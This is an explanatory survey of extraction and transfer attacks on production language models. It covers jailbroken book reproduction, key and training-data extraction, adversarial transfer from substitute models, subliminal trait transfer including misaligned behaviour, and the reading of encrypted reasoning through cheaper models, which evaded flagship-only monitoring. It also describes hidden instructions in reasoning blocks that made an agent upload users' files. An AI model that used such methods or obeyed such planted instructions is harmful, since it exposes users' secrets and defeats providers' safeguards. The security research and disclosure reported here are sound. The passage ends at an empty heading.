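Some production models have reproduced much of a book in only a few hundred queries. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 13 books in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model a book's opening words and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the team used a jailbreak, but the other two complied without one. The researchers counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and appeared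 in the same order. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and no model could continue it accurately.

The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost, excluding the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
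| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% or less of a book. The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank their overall risk. The team did not test cheaper models from the same families, such as Haiku or GPT-4.1 mini, which would probably reproduce less.

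Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on September 9, 2025, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat app. When the 90-day waiting period ended, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

In a disputed paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text, and reported recovering up to 85–90% of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They sampled 100 answers for each excerpt and counted any match of five or more words. Cooper argues that such short matches often arise by chance, that the summaries may reveal some of the wording, and that the paper lacks the controls needed to measure either effect.

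The paper's own breakdown supports much of this criticism. When the researchers fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, the matches covered 48.5% of the average book. But 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 or more words, which therefore covered roughly 3% of the average book.

Still, chance and leaky summaries can't easily explain the longest matches, one of which exceeded 460 words, and Cooper accepts these as genuine. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o's matching passages of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the novel *Coraline*. Without fine-tuning, it never matched more than 26 consecutive words from any of the 81 books. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) tries to settle such disputes by formally defining what counts as valid evidence, partly because litigants now cite these studies in court.

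Credentials are much shorter than books, but leaking them can do more immediate harm. Programmers often publish API keys by accident in shared code, which then ends up in training data. In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a local copy on a target model's answers and searched the copy for keys, so most of the work required no further queries to the target. For controlled tests, they planted real keys in open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning. Their method beat earlier ones by up to 57.1%.

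They also report recovering credentials from three deployed systems, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. The planted keys show that the search can work on small models, but not how often a model memorizes a key it met by chance in ordinary training. (Private data that researchers have found in encrypted reasoning blocks came from users' sessions, not from training.)

Attackers can also extract the examples that developers use to teach a model how to behave. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes prompting open models with the special markers that separate turns in a chat. Many of the outputs were identical or very close to real training examples, which the researchers could check only for models with public training data. Providers can block some versions of the attack by rejecting such markers, as OpenAI already does with the one that ends a document.

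### What the defences leave exposed

Removing duplicates from the training data addresses one of the main causes of memorization. The 2022 study found that deduplication cut the share memorized from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages that originally appeared fewer than 35 times. It didn't help with passages that originally appeared more than about 100 times, probably because slightly different copies survived. A famous book is likely to have many such copies. Nasr's team estimated that deduplication reduced the number of extractable sequences in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model by only 5%, from 4.37 million to 4.15 million.

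Differential privacy is a stricter training method that limits how much any single record can change the model. It works for a medical note that appears once, but not for a passage with thousands of copies, because removing one copy barely changes the model. It also makes training slower and the model worse. Liu, Evans and Xiong prove that this kind of guarantee doesn't by itself limit extraction. For example, a famous sentence may be easy to extract whether or not a particular document was in the training data.

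Providers also train models to refuse requests for long verbatim passages. This hides the text from ordinary users but leaves it in the weights. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues could compare Meta's Llama 3.1 405B before and after chat training because Meta released both sets of weights. The earlier version reproduced a lot of book text and the later one very little, but fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami brought most of it back. A provider that sells fine-tuning therefore gives customers a way to undo this protection. Refusals can also be inconsistent. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with it.

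Output filters check an answer for protected text before the customer sees it. They don't rely on the model to withhold that text, so they can still work after fine-tuning, and they lowered some of Gemini's scores in the *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* experiments. But a filter can only block protected text it recognizes. In the book experiments, Gemini's filter cut off the text after several requests, until Ahmed's team changed the settings and wording of their requests.

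Limiting prompt length would make memorized text harder to extract, as Carlini, Lee and colleagues suggested in 2022. However, support for long prompts is now a major selling point, even for small models such as GPT-5.6 Luna. A limit would also have done little to stop the book extractions, which began with only a sentence or two.

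## Faults found in a small model that carry over to a larger one

A fault found in a small model may also exist in larger related models. The oldest evidence for this comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong but a person would still read them correctly. An adversarial example transfers if it also causes errors in a model it wasn't designed for.

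Transfer matters because the usual way to make an adversarial example requires the model's weights. The attacker uses them to calculate how each part of the input affects the output, then changes every part slightly in the direction that makes an error more likely. An API customer can't do this with a model whose weights are hidden, but can do it with a copy and try the resulting examples on the original.

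An attacker may be able to fool a model using only a rough copy of it. Suppose a spam filter computes $t = 2x_1 - 3x_2 - 1$ and labels a message "spam" when $t$ is positive, while the copy computes $t = 1.5x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.8$. For the input (0.9, 0.2), the filter's total is 0.2 and the copy's is 0.15, so both label it "spam". The attacker can see from the copy's weights that lowering $x_1$ and raising $x_2$ will reduce the total. Changing each by 0.1, to (0.8, 0.3), lowers the copy's total to −0.2 and the filter's to −0.3, so both label it "not spam". The copy's weights are off by a quarter and a third, but the attacker uses only their signs to decide which way to change each input.

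### Substitutes for three image classifiers

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tried this on services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They uploaded a public set of handwritten digits to each service, which automatically trained a classifier and kept it on its own servers. The attack used only the digit, from 0 to 9, that the classifier returned for each image.

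The researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had MetaMind's API label them and trained a local model, called a substitute, on the labels. They then shifted each image's pixels according to how the substitute responded to them, had the API label the new images and trained again. Each round doubled the number of images, so six rounds took 6,400 queries. The substitute recognized only 67% of test digits, compared with about 95% for MetaMind's classifier. Yet when the researchers altered 10,000 test images to fool the substitute, MetaMind misread 78.72% of them. A second substitute, which started from 150 images in the public test set, raised this to 84.24%. Each pixel changed by up to 30% of the range from black to white, which the researchers considered small enough for people to read the digits.

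For Amazon and Google, they also tried logistic regression, a simple linear type of classifier like the spam filter above.

| Service | Queries | Errors, neural-network substitute | Errors, logistic-regression substitute | Errors on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 6,400 | 78.72% | not tested | 5% |
| Amazon | 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 8% |
| Amazon | 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 8% |
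| Amazon | 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 8% |
| Google | 800 | 84.50% | 88.94% | 8% |
| Google | 2,000 | 91.57% | 97.72% | 8% |
| Google | 6,400 | 97.17% | 92.05% | 8% |

The runs with 2,000 queries used a more selective method of choosing images. A substitute model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well its images transferred. In a separate test on traffic signs, images from a substitute that recognized 60% of signs transferred about as well as those from substitutes that recognized 71%.

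These were small classifiers that the researchers had set up themselves. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service was meant for customers' own data, unlike Cloud Vision, which Google had already trained on a large collection of its own. The 2016 results therefore provide little evidence about how well faults transfer to a company's main product.

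### Copies of commercial translators

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, sent about 4.5 million English sentences to the commercial translation services of Google, Bing and Systran and trained copies on the German translations. They estimated that the data for a copy could cost as little as $10. The copies scored within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. For example, Bing scored 32.9 and its copy scored 32.4.

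The team then searched the copies for two kinds of fault. In the first, a small edit to the English turned a chosen German word into its opposite. In the second, nonsense input produced a vulgar or threatening translation.

| Service | Word flips that worked on the copy | Share of those that transferred | Nonsense that worked on the copy | Share of those that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 88.0% | 17.5% |
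| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 90.5% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 91.0% | 11.0% |

Researchers made Google's translator give a temperature as 22°C by changing 100°F to 102°F in a plea for help. They also used a copy of Bing's translator to find a phrase that made Bing omit everything after it from the translation. The phrase worked in 76 of 100 test sentences.

The transfer rates are much lower than in 2016, partly because these attacks had to produce a particular wrong translation, while any of nine wrong digits counted as an error for the image classifiers. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt independently has a 22% chance of transferring, ten attempts give a 92% chance that at least one works.

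Wallace and colleagues notified the three companies and proposed a defence in which the service would sometimes return a slightly different translation, chosen to mislead anyone training a copy on it. In a laboratory test, the defence lowered the transfer rate from 38% to 27%, but it made translations slower and slightly worse.

### Why faults transfer

One likely cause is shared training data. Wallace's team also built a translator from public data without querying Google, and faults found in it transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as faults found in the copy. In another test, they trained two translators on separate halves of one collection of talks. Faults transferred between them 11.5% of the time, though their shared architecture may explain some of that. The rate was 38% between a translator and a copy trained on its answers, so imitation clearly adds to the faults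 two models would share anyway.

A second proposed cause is that models trained for the same task develop similar internal representations, the vectors into which they convert their inputs. If two models place the digits 3 and 8 close together, the same change may turn a 3 into an 8 for both. With slightly smaller pixel changes than in the main test, MetaMind classified 89% of altered 3s as 8s. Papernot and colleagues also found that their substitutes and targets responded to input changes in correlated ways. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports transfer even between classifiers built with different techniques.

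Distillation can pass a larger model's faults directly to a smaller one. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) compared small language models with a teacher twice as wide. It reports that distillation increased the students' agreement with the teacher's wrong predictions more than with its right ones, an effect it calls "negative asymmetric transfer". The students' smaller capacity limited how much they copied. A fault in a distilled model may therefore come from its teacher, but many of the teacher's faults won't appear in the student.

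The third proposed cause is common ancestry. Training usually starts from random weights, and two models that start from the same ones may share accidental features that have nothing to do with their task. (Shared servers can also expose a larger model through a smaller one.)

### Subliminal learning as a test of ancestry

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, an effect that depends strongly on whether the teacher and student models share a base model. For example, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any answer that contained more than numbers and trained a student on the rest. When the student came from the same base model as the teacher, it often began to name the owl as its favourite animal. They also trained a control student on numbers from a model without the instruction, to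 isolate the effect of the number training itself.

According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud's team found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. They mostly didn't find it when the teacher and student came from different base models. They also reported that misaligned behaviour could pass from teacher to student through number sequences and reasoning traces.

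van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the basic result, using 10,000 number sequences per student. In Qwen, a preference for Donald Trump raised the share of answers that named him from 0.06% in the control to 78%. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, even though each student had the same base model as its teacher. Shared ancestry is therefore no guarantee of transfer. Some preferences even moved the wrong way, and Qwen students named elephants less often after training on numbers from an elephant-loving teacher.

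A theorem from Cloud's team helps explain why a shared starting point matters. Suppose a teacher and student begin with identical weights, and the teacher's weights shift by a small amount $\Delta_T$ as it acquires the trait. Its outputs on unrelated inputs then change by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ towards those outputs, its weights shift by

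$$\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the first controls its preference for owls. A number the model outputs rises by 1 when the first weight rises by 1, and by 2 when the second does. The teacher's first weight is 1 higher than the student's, so its output is also 1 higher. With $\eta = 0.1$, training on that output raises the student's first weight by 0.1 and its second by 0.2. The student's preference for owls grows even though it trained only on numbers. In a student with different starting weights, the output might fall as the first weight rises, and the same training would then lower that weight.

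*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem guarantees the direction of only the first step. In the example, the student's second weight also changed, although the teacher's had not, and such side effects can build up over a long training run.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) used small networks with ten outputs for digits and some spare outputs that had no task. They trained one network, the teacher, to recognize digits, then trained another, the student, to match only the teacher's spare outputs on random noise. The student learned to recognize digits without seeing any, but only if it had started from the same weights as the teacher.

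### How far traits spread between models

Language models follow this rule less strictly. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), the rule held in toy networks but not at larger scale. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo measured how the effect changes as the teacher and student become less closely related, mostly using Pythia models with 160 million parameters. They counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

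| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes, 160 million and 410 million | 18% | 1.9 points |
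| Different architectures, Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

All six results were statistically significant, so shared starting weights aren't necessary, but the effect was much stronger with them. The results for the OLMo models were less clear. Sharing the training data but not the starting weights put 48% of students above every control, compared with 37% for sharing the starting weights but not the data.

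The row for different sizes is the most relevant to a provider's product line. Models of different widths can't share starting weights, and in these results, belonging to the same family helped little more than having a similar tokenizer. Two products tuned from the same base model are much more closely related than a typical small model and its provider's flagship.

Tests between model families have mostly found little or no transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports none between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill, counting letters, instead of a preference. Answers from a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters improved a student built on the same model, but a Nemotron student reached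 only 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found weak transfer between families when they used a million number sequences. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers and the Llama student in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. The training method also mattered a great deal. With 25,800 sequences, a Qwen student named cats 3% of the time when they updated all its weights, but 87% when they trained only a very small add-on to the weights. Failing to find transfer with one training method is therefore weak evidence that it can't happen.

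Transfer between models was more common when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In Tang's experiments, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The 160-million-parameter Pythia passed it to every larger Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters, but picked up little from them. Much of the transfer came from the probabilities of animal names. When the researchers excluded those names in one version of the experiment, almost nothing passed from the 160-million model to the 410-million one.

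Subliminal learning requires training one model on another's outputs, so it is only indirect evidence about whether an input that fools a small model will fool a larger one. It does suggest that two models being in the same family is a weak reason to expect them to share faults, unless they also share a base model or a teacher.

### Testing a large model through a small one

Inputs that defeat one chat model's safeguards sometimes defeat another's, but success on one doesn't guarantee success on the other.

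A provider can look for faults in its flagship model more cheaply by running a broad search on its small model and retrying only the inputs that exposed faults. At list prices, GPT-6 Luna costs a hundredth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra, so the retries could easily cost more than the search. If faults transferred at the same 22% rate as the word flips on Google, 1,000 faults found in the small model would lead to 220 in the large one.

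Searching the small model for faults can't reveal those that only the large model has, such as faults that depend on skills the small one lacks. Finding no faults in the small model is therefore poor evidence that the large one is safe. An attacker also needs only one fault that transfers, while the provider has to find nearly all of them.

Testing through another model can also reveal faults that direct testing misses. Papernot's team trained a digit classifier to resist altered images. Direct attacks using the classifier's own weights fooled it only 10.12% of the time, while images made with a substitute model fooled it 38.54% of the time. The training had mostly hidden which changes the classifier was sensitive to, without making it much less sensitive to large ones. When the team trained the classifier on images with larger alterations, the substitute's success rate fell to 1.31%.

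## A flagship model's hidden reasoning read through its cheaper relative

In early July 2026, researchers got cheap models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to write out text that stronger models from the same companies had produced and the companies had encrypted. This worked because each API's servers decrypted the text and passed it to whichever model the customer chose. The two models had to run behind the same API, but they didn't need to share any faults, training data or ancestry.

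The text was the stronger models' reasoning traces. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) extracted these traces from all three companies' models. They also recovered strangers' passwords from traces that developers had published but could not read.

### Why providers hide reasoning and still send it out

Providers' commercial reason for hiding traces is to hinder distillation. An answer gives a student model only the teacher's conclusion, while a trace gives the steps that led to it, which the student can learn through ordinary training on text. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small open-weight model scored 68.4% on a mathematics test after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone, and 76.0% when the training data also included approximate traces reconstructed from the answers and summaries.

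Traces can also contain material that a provider wants to keep out of answers. Developers train models not to give users dangerous details, but they are wary of training on the content of the traces because a model might learn to hide its intentions in them. In one of the team's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 gave car makers harmless advice on preventing theft, but its trace covered the weaknesses that thieves exploit.

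All three companies therefore show customers a summary of the trace or nothing. Their APIs also send customers the complete trace, but encrypted. The cryptographer Green (2026) explains why in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. A model that uses tools may need dozens of exchanges with the customer's program to finish one task, and it needs its earlier reasoning to continue. The provider could store that reasoning, but many API conversations have no lasting record on the server, and some customers choose to have the provider keep none of their data.

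The customer's program stores the reasoning instead, as an encrypted block that it receives with each answer and sends back with the next request. The server decrypts the block, gives the text to the model and can then discard it.

### What the encryption guaranteed

The providers haven't published their exact methods, but the blocks behave like the output of authenticated encryption. This method scrambles the text with a secret key, so nobody without the key can read it. It also adds a tag, a short code computed from the scrambled text and a secret key. If the customer changes even one character, the tag no longer matches and the server rejects the block.

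The tag can also cover associated data, which is information that isn't secret but that nobody should be able to change, such as the name of the model that wrote the block.

Authenticated encryption proves that a block is genuine and unaltered, but it restricts where someone can use the block only if the provider includes that restriction in the associated data. A train ticket that nobody can forge is still good for any journey if it has no date or route printed on it.

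Green tested this in May 2026. Editing a block always caused an error, but an unedited block worked later in the same conversation, in a new conversation and in a different customer's account. OpenAI's blocks also worked with different OpenAI models, while the Claude models were less consistent. Green concluded that each company was probably using one global key for all its customers.

Green looked for signs of the block's content in later answers, because the server could accept the block without the model being able to read it. In one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one account. Green then sent the block to a new conversation in another account, and the number appeared in the answer although nobody had mentioned it. But if the first conversation included an instruction to keep something secret, the models mostly followed it in the second one too, so Green could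 not reliably extract secrets this way. Green invited others to try.

Green also found a side channel that better encryption wouldn't close. A customer can estimate the amount of hidden reasoning from the size of the block, the number of tokens billed and the response time. If a model reasons longer about some values of a secret than others, the customer can work out the value without reading the trace. Green used this to recover an eight-bit secret from an application's instructions.

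Panfilov and colleagues distinguish three ways a block can be portable. Each has a legitimate use, which may be why the providers allowed them.

| Where a block works | Honest use | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| In other sessions | Trimming or rearranging a long conversation | Moving the reasoning to a conversation designed to reveal it |
| In other users' accounts | Continuing a session that someone else has shared | Reading private data in strangers' blocks |
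| With other models | Switching to a cheaper model partway through a task | Choosing the model that is worst at keeping the reasoning private |

### Reading Opus through Haiku

One model could read another's reasoning blocks, so Panfilov and colleagues had a weaker model write out a stronger one's reasoning. Providers had trained their flagships not to reveal their reasoning and added filters to catch leaks, but some of their cheaper models had much weaker protection. For each provider, the researchers looked for the weakest model that could read the other models' blocks and would copy them out.

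| Provider | Model that read the blocks | Blocks it could read in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Those of every Claude model tested except Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | Those of the GPT-5.6 series and earlier models |
| Google | Gemini Robotics 1.6 | Those of the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 series |

The server decrypted each block as it would for an honest customer, and the cheap model repeated the contents without breaking any encryption. The flagship took no part in this step, so a provider that watched only that model for attempts to extract reasoning would have missed them.

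In the main experiment, the researchers could use the same request for every trace with Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.6 Luna, which is more capable, was less compliant, so they had to change their approach from block to block.

Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable model in the test, was the exception. It could read the other Claude models' blocks, but no other model could read its own. A customer could therefore move a conversation to Fable 5 with its reasoning intact, but not from Fable 5 to another model. This shows that in July Anthropic could already prevent cheaper models from reading the blocks of at least one model.

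#### Checking the extracted text

The researchers had no original traces to compare with their copies, so they compared lengths. They gave the models 120 programming problems from Codeforces, a competition website, and noted how many reasoning tokens the API reported for each answer. They then extracted the reasoning and used the same model's API to count the tokens in the copy. If the API had reported 8,000 tokens and the copy had only 2,000, most of the trace would be missing. For most problems, the two counts were close.

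This is good evidence that the cheap models were neither summarizing the traces nor leaving out large parts. It can't show that every word is right, since a copy with a wrong number or an altered sentence could have the same length. The check also depends on the API reporting reasoning tokens accurately, which the team considered likely because providers bill for them.

#### The price of 10,000 traces

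Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 traces with Haiku 4.5 would cost about $720. They assume 12,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per trace, or 120 million of each in total. At $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the input would cost $120 and the output $600.

The estimate leaves out the cost of generating the traces. Writing 120 million tokens with GPT-6 Astra, for example, would cost $6,000 at its list price of $50 per million. Anyone distilling from a flagship's answers has to pay for its reasoning anyway, so decoding would have added only about an eighth to that bill. An attacker could avoid the $6,000 by collecting blocks that other people had already paid for and published.

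### Passwords in published sessions

Developers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, for example so that others can reproduce an experiment. They may delete names and passwords from the visible text, but they can't check the encrypted blocks for them. Because the blocks worked in any account, a stranger could extract any names and passwords left inside.

Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and decoded the 315,320 blocks in them. They then used a language model to flag private information in the decoded text. Only 0.3% of the blocks contained any, but sessions averaged 47 blocks, and 4.9% of sessions leaked at least one sensitive item.

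Some sessions were benchmark runs, in which the agent works for an invented person with an invented passport and payment card. Real users' sessions yielded 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys and 30 personal email addresses, among other things. The team deleted the secrets after counting them.

Of the 704 items from real users, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Users may have removed them before publishing, or the agent may have drawn them from its stored memory of earlier sessions. A few could be mistakes by the model that decoded the blocks, since they can't be checked against the visible text. The other 640 appeared in the conversation, which is further evidence that the copies were broadly accurate.

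Requests to clean up a session were a common cause of leaks. An agent removing a password often wrote it into its hidden reasoning as a reminder of what to delete. In one public session, an OpenAI coding agent was preparing a project for publication, and its reasoning listed the API keys it had to remove.

Encrypted blocks can also carry hidden instructions into a session. A developer who continues a stranger's published session sends its blocks to the model without being able to inspect them, and the model treats their content as its own earlier thinking. The team showed in controlled tests that instructions hidden this way could make an agent upload the user's files to an outside server. Software that scans only the visible conversation would not find them.

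### From Green's report to the July campaign

Green reported the portable blocks and the side channel to OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing on May 29. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce the findings, and Green's scripts arrived too late to help. Anthropic saw no security problem in either finding but considered adding a warning for developers to its documentation. Green still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts, but couldn't say exactly what harm this would prevent.

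The second report got a stronger response. Panfilov and colleagues sent it to Microsoft, Hugging Face and the three providers before publication. All the providers acknowledged it, and the researchers then found the same attacks no longer worked. By August they could not repeat their main experiment.

By then, others had used the weakness at scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an operation that copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and had a model write it out in another. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) dates the first activity to July 1, about a month after Green's post. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 matching requests from 4,000 users, or about four each, so few of those accounts would have stood out by volume alone. There were 15,000 suspicious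 users by July 28, when OpenAI stopped the operation.

OpenAI says the operators did not break its encryption or access stored conversations. It fixed the bug that let reasoning move between conversations, tightened its sign-up controls and banned accounts. The published account doesn't establish that the operators used a cheaper model to read the hidden reasoning, so the evidence that a cheaper model can do this comes from Panfilov's experiments.

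OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, but isn't sure that all the activity was connected. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons", so outsiders can't check it. Moonshot has faced accusations of wider copying campaigns, and Panfilov's team separately looked for signs of Claude's reasoning in Kimi K3, but neither the accusations nor that search would show who ran this operation.

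The summer fixes did not close every route. In October, *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) reported that a flaw involving compaction, the condensing of long conversations, had also allowed large-scale distillation from OpenAI's models.

### Tying a block to its place

The most direct fix is to include the user, conversation and model a block belongs to in its associated data. Suppose the server computes the tag from the block together with "user 17, conversation 5, Opus 4.8". When a request arrives, the server checks the tag using that request's details. If user 23 sends the block, or user 17 sends it to Haiku, the tag doesn't match and the server refuses to decrypt the block.

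Each detail prevents a different attack. Binding blocks to users would have protected the passwords in published sessions, but a distiller could still have decoded traces from its own account. Binding them to models stops anyone from using a cheaper relative to decode a flagship's reasoning. Binding them to conversations stops anyone from moving a block to a new conversation. The provider can also include a fingerprint of all the preceding messages, which makes the block invalid if someone changes any of them.

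A provider could instead keep the traces on its server and give the customer only a random identifier, leaving the customer no encrypted text to collect or publish. But the provider would have to store much more data, which conflicts with promises to retain nothing. The server would also have to check that each identifier came from the right customer and conversation, or identifiers could be reused elsewhere as easily as the encrypted blocks were. A provider could also delete the reasoning after each answer, as some already allow, but the model would then have to start its reasoning over each time.

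Even with these repairs, the model that uses a trace must receive it decrypted, so a customer can still try to prompt that model to reveal its own reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues therefore describe encrypted reasoning as at best "semi-hidden" and recommend also training models to refuse such requests.

OpenAI combined several of these measures in GPT-6.2, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The API now binds reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards any reasoning that follows an edited message. It also stops older, less protected models from reading the reasoning of newer ones.

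This also affects honest developers whose programs edit conversations. To save tokens, many shorten old messages, cut long tool results or change settings partway through a task. With GPT-6.2, the API then discards all reasoning after the point of the edit. The model may have to redo that reasoning, which takes more time and money and can make its answer worse. OpenAI recommends that developers only add to the end of a conversation, or shorten it with the company's compaction feature, which preserves later reasoning.

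Anthropic announced its own measures on October 12, including new classifiers to detect extraction attempts. The company reported that the amount of reasoning extracted through its systems had fallen by between 90% and more than 99%, and that the classifiers blocked fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. It also asked some developers to change their software. Customers still pay for blocked requests.

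### How well OpenAI's repairs worked

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, reports tests in which six AI attackers tried to extract reasoning and adapted their methods to the responses they got. The attackers had only the information an outside customer would have. Attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

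Earlier reasoning thus went from being the easier target to the harder one. Binding should have this effect, since it mainly stops people from reusing old blocks in new settings. Reasoning about the current request is still in its original setting, so only the model's training and OpenAI's filters protect it. But the comparison can't show how much each measure contributed, because OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together.

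With enough attempts, an attacker can obtain some traces even at a low success rate. OpenAI has not published how many of the 16,000 requests on July 24 and 25 succeeded. At the rates for earlier requests, that many attempts would yield about 8,640 traces from the original GPT-6 Astra and 32 from GPT-6.2 Astra. At the rates for current requests, they would yield about 3,660 from the original and 144 from GPT-6.2 Astra. A determined attacker would also look for methods that OpenAI's six attackers had not found.

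日本時事新聞 reports that the results don't include how often the new safeguards block legitimate requests. A filter can always reduce successful attacks by blocking more requests, so a customer would need both figures to judge the change.

### Are exact traces worth more than summaries?

All this effort assumes that the exact trace teaches a student model much more than the summary customers can already see. To test this, OpenAI had a model of GPT-6 Astra's class carry out programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained one copy of a student model on the summaries and another on the full traces. Both copies then went through a short round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results.

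OpenAI scored the students on two security benchmarks. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in software such as browsers. The token budgets below are weighted counts of how much the student could write during a task.

| Benchmark | Stage | Token budget | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Largest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
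| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | Largest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

With a large token budget, the student trained on full traces did better than the one trained on summaries on both benchmarks, before and after reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded that protecting exact traces limits the transfer of dangerous skills, even when the original tasks were legitimate. But with a small budget, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, probably because training on long traces teaches a model to think at length, which doesn't help if it runs out of tokens.

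Reinforcement learning also made the traces matter less on SEC-bench Pro. The student trained on full traces scored almost nine times as high as the other student before reinforcement learning, and about 1.25 times as high after it. On ExploitBench, the ratio hardly changed. OpenAI used one student model and one training procedure, and has said it will test others.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually test defences straight after distillation, although a real attacker would keep training the student. In their experiments, students that went through reinforcement learning gained as much from data easily available through current APIs as from the full hidden traces. They conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it reveals enough for an attacker to reconstruct an approximate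 trace.

Both results can be right. OpenAI's student learned directly from the summaries, whereas an attacker might first expand them into approximate traces. OpenAI also gave its students only light reinforcement learning. If the findings of Javaheri and colleagues also hold for security tasks, hiding the exact trace will slow a well-equipped rival much less than we would expect from OpenAI's figures. The repairs would still protect users' passwords, which an attacker can't reconstruct from a summary that omits them.

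### A check that users lose

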